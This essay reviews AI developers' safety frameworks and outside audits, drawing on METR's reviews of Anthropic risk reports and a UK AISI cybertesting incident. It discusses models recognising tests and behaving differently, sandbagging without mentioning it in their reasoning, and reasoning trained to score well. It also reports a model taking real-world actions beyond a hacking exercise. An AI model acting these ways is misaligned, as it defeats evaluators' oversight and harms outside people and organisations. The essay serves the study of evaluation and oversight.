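The aviation and nuclear industries learned much of what they know about safety from accidents. Stelling and colleagues give four reasons why AI developers may not be able to learn that way. Some harms could be global or irreversible. Models' abilities can improve suddenly, before anyone has built suitable safeguards. A model might hide what it can do or evade its restrictions. And companies may feel strong pressure to put speed ahead of safety. The researchers conclude that AI needs more advance preparation than older industries did.

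The same differences make some of the older rules hard to follow. An AI model may behave better when it is being tested, so developers can't rely on test results as engineers do when they test an aircraft wing to destruction. AI developers also lack aviation's long record of failures from which to estimate risks. No company in SaferAI's assessment had published probabilities for the dangers it described, and a company that made some up would have scored higher without being any safer.

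A developer doesn't need better science to decide how much risk to accept. It could announce today that it will not accept more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing a thousand people, even though nobody can yet show that a particular model meets such a limit. Without a limit, the developer can decide after each test that whatever risk remains is acceptable.

Rules about who decides and who checks carry over best because they don't depend on knowing how a model will fail. An internal auditor can find out whether staff ran the tests they reported, and a board can ask why a manager dismissed a warning. The immaturity of AI science is therefore a poor excuse for having no auditor, though it reasonably excuses vague predictions. The median company falls furthest behind the combined best of all twelve companies on these rules, by 55 percentage points.

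Cohere's framework leaves out the risk that a model will copy itself or act on its own, on the grounds that studies of such risks still use limited methods. Under the weak precautionary principle, the poor state of the research doesn't justify ignoring a danger. Cohere would have a good reason to leave this risk out if it had tested its models and found them incapable of either behavior.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that anyone could yet write an adequate standard for the risk of losing control of AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims about this are too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute. In Cotra's view, companies and outside investigators first need to produce and publish far more evidence. Companies could then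 copy one another's methods in detail, and independent scientists could help decide how to trade safety against speed.

This does not excuse companies from acting in the meantime. Cotra thinks they should slow down as much as is needed to manage the risk, and that they could slow down more than they have. Doctors treated dangerous diseases before anyone knew the best treatment, but they had less excuse for not recording what happened to their patients.

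### A sound conclusion and a weak argument

METR did not use a scorecard when it reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 account of the dangers of its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and very unlikely to have a severe harmful tendency that affects all their behaviour and has gone unnoticed. If a harmful tendency appears only in some situations, Anthropic expects its safeguards to prevent a catastrophe in most cases. It concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning harmful tendencies in the models themselves, was low, whereas in February it had rated the risk "very low".

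Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

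The main reason to think Anthropic's models were safe, their limited capability, will disappear as they improve. METR has already seen signs of this in a related area, the automation of AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from models that automate this research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

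If Anthropic's methods would have missed a much greater danger, it was partly relying on luck, even if the models were safe. Anthropic can reasonably argue that these models were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe, but that is no reason to assume the same methods will be good enough for the next ones.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

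METR later got much better access for a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment of that evidence, and Mother Jones reports that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Even if the concern about competitors is genuine, evidence that the people at risk can't see can do little to justify the risk to them.

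### What a passed test shows

A dangerous model can pass a test by chance. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge 43 times, with a live internet connection and without the model's usual safeguards. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in nine of those runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a developer would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong in a single run, and a 31% chance in five runs.

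Rarer faults are much harder to find. If a model misbehaved in one run out of 1,000, there would be a 96% chance that none of the 43 runs would show the fault. Customers who gave it a million similar tasks could expect it to misbehave about 1,000 times.

Running more tests solves this problem only if the model behaves in the tests as it would in use. Suppose one new model in ten has a dangerous tendency, and a test never flags a safe model. The more of the dangerous models the test catches, the more a pass should reassure the developer.

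| Dangerous models that the test catches | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1% |
| 40% | 6% |
| 10% | 9% |
| None | 10% |

If a model recognises a test and behaves well because of it, the developer can move from the top row to the bottom one without any change in the result on paper. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its August argument, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. METR (2026) raised a similar concern in March in its review of an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Recognising a test can also distort results by making a model behave worse. In Anthropic's hacking exercise, two newer Claude models did serious damage only after working out that the exercise was simulated.

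Developers look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, but the model could hide them. For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, in February 2026, Anthropic had another model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for deliberate underperformance or refusals. If the check found nothing, Anthropic could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all the transcripts from those tests contained anything the checking model could recognise. The check would reveal little about a model that underperformed without mentioning it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes the card and argues that developers shouldn't rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal a plan to underperform, especially when the stakes are highest.

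Training can weaken this evidence further. Thezvi's commentary on the August report notes that Anthropic had exposed its models' reasoning to grading quite a lot during training, which could teach a model to write reasoning that scores well. Cotra has the same worry about alignment benchmarks, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a model with a good score is safer or has just learned to do well on the benchmark.

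Sometimes a test produces no usable result. One test in the Opus 4.6 card measured whether the model could time harmful actions to avoid being caught. According to thezvi, the testers had drawn out so little of the model's ability that Anthropic lost confidence in the result and had nothing to replace it with. Anthropic was right to disclose this. If it had written only that it "found no evidence" of the ability, that would have been true, but readers might have thought it had looked properly.

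A developer could plant faults in copies of a model before paying for the $12 million check, which would also show how much confidence a pass justifies. Anthropic has deliberately trained models to misbehave, and it uses what it learned from them in its August argument. On that evidence alone, it considers a severe hidden fault in its real models only "somewhat unlikely". This caution is appropriate, because a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. Companies that report clean results should also report how many planted faults the same tests caught and missed.
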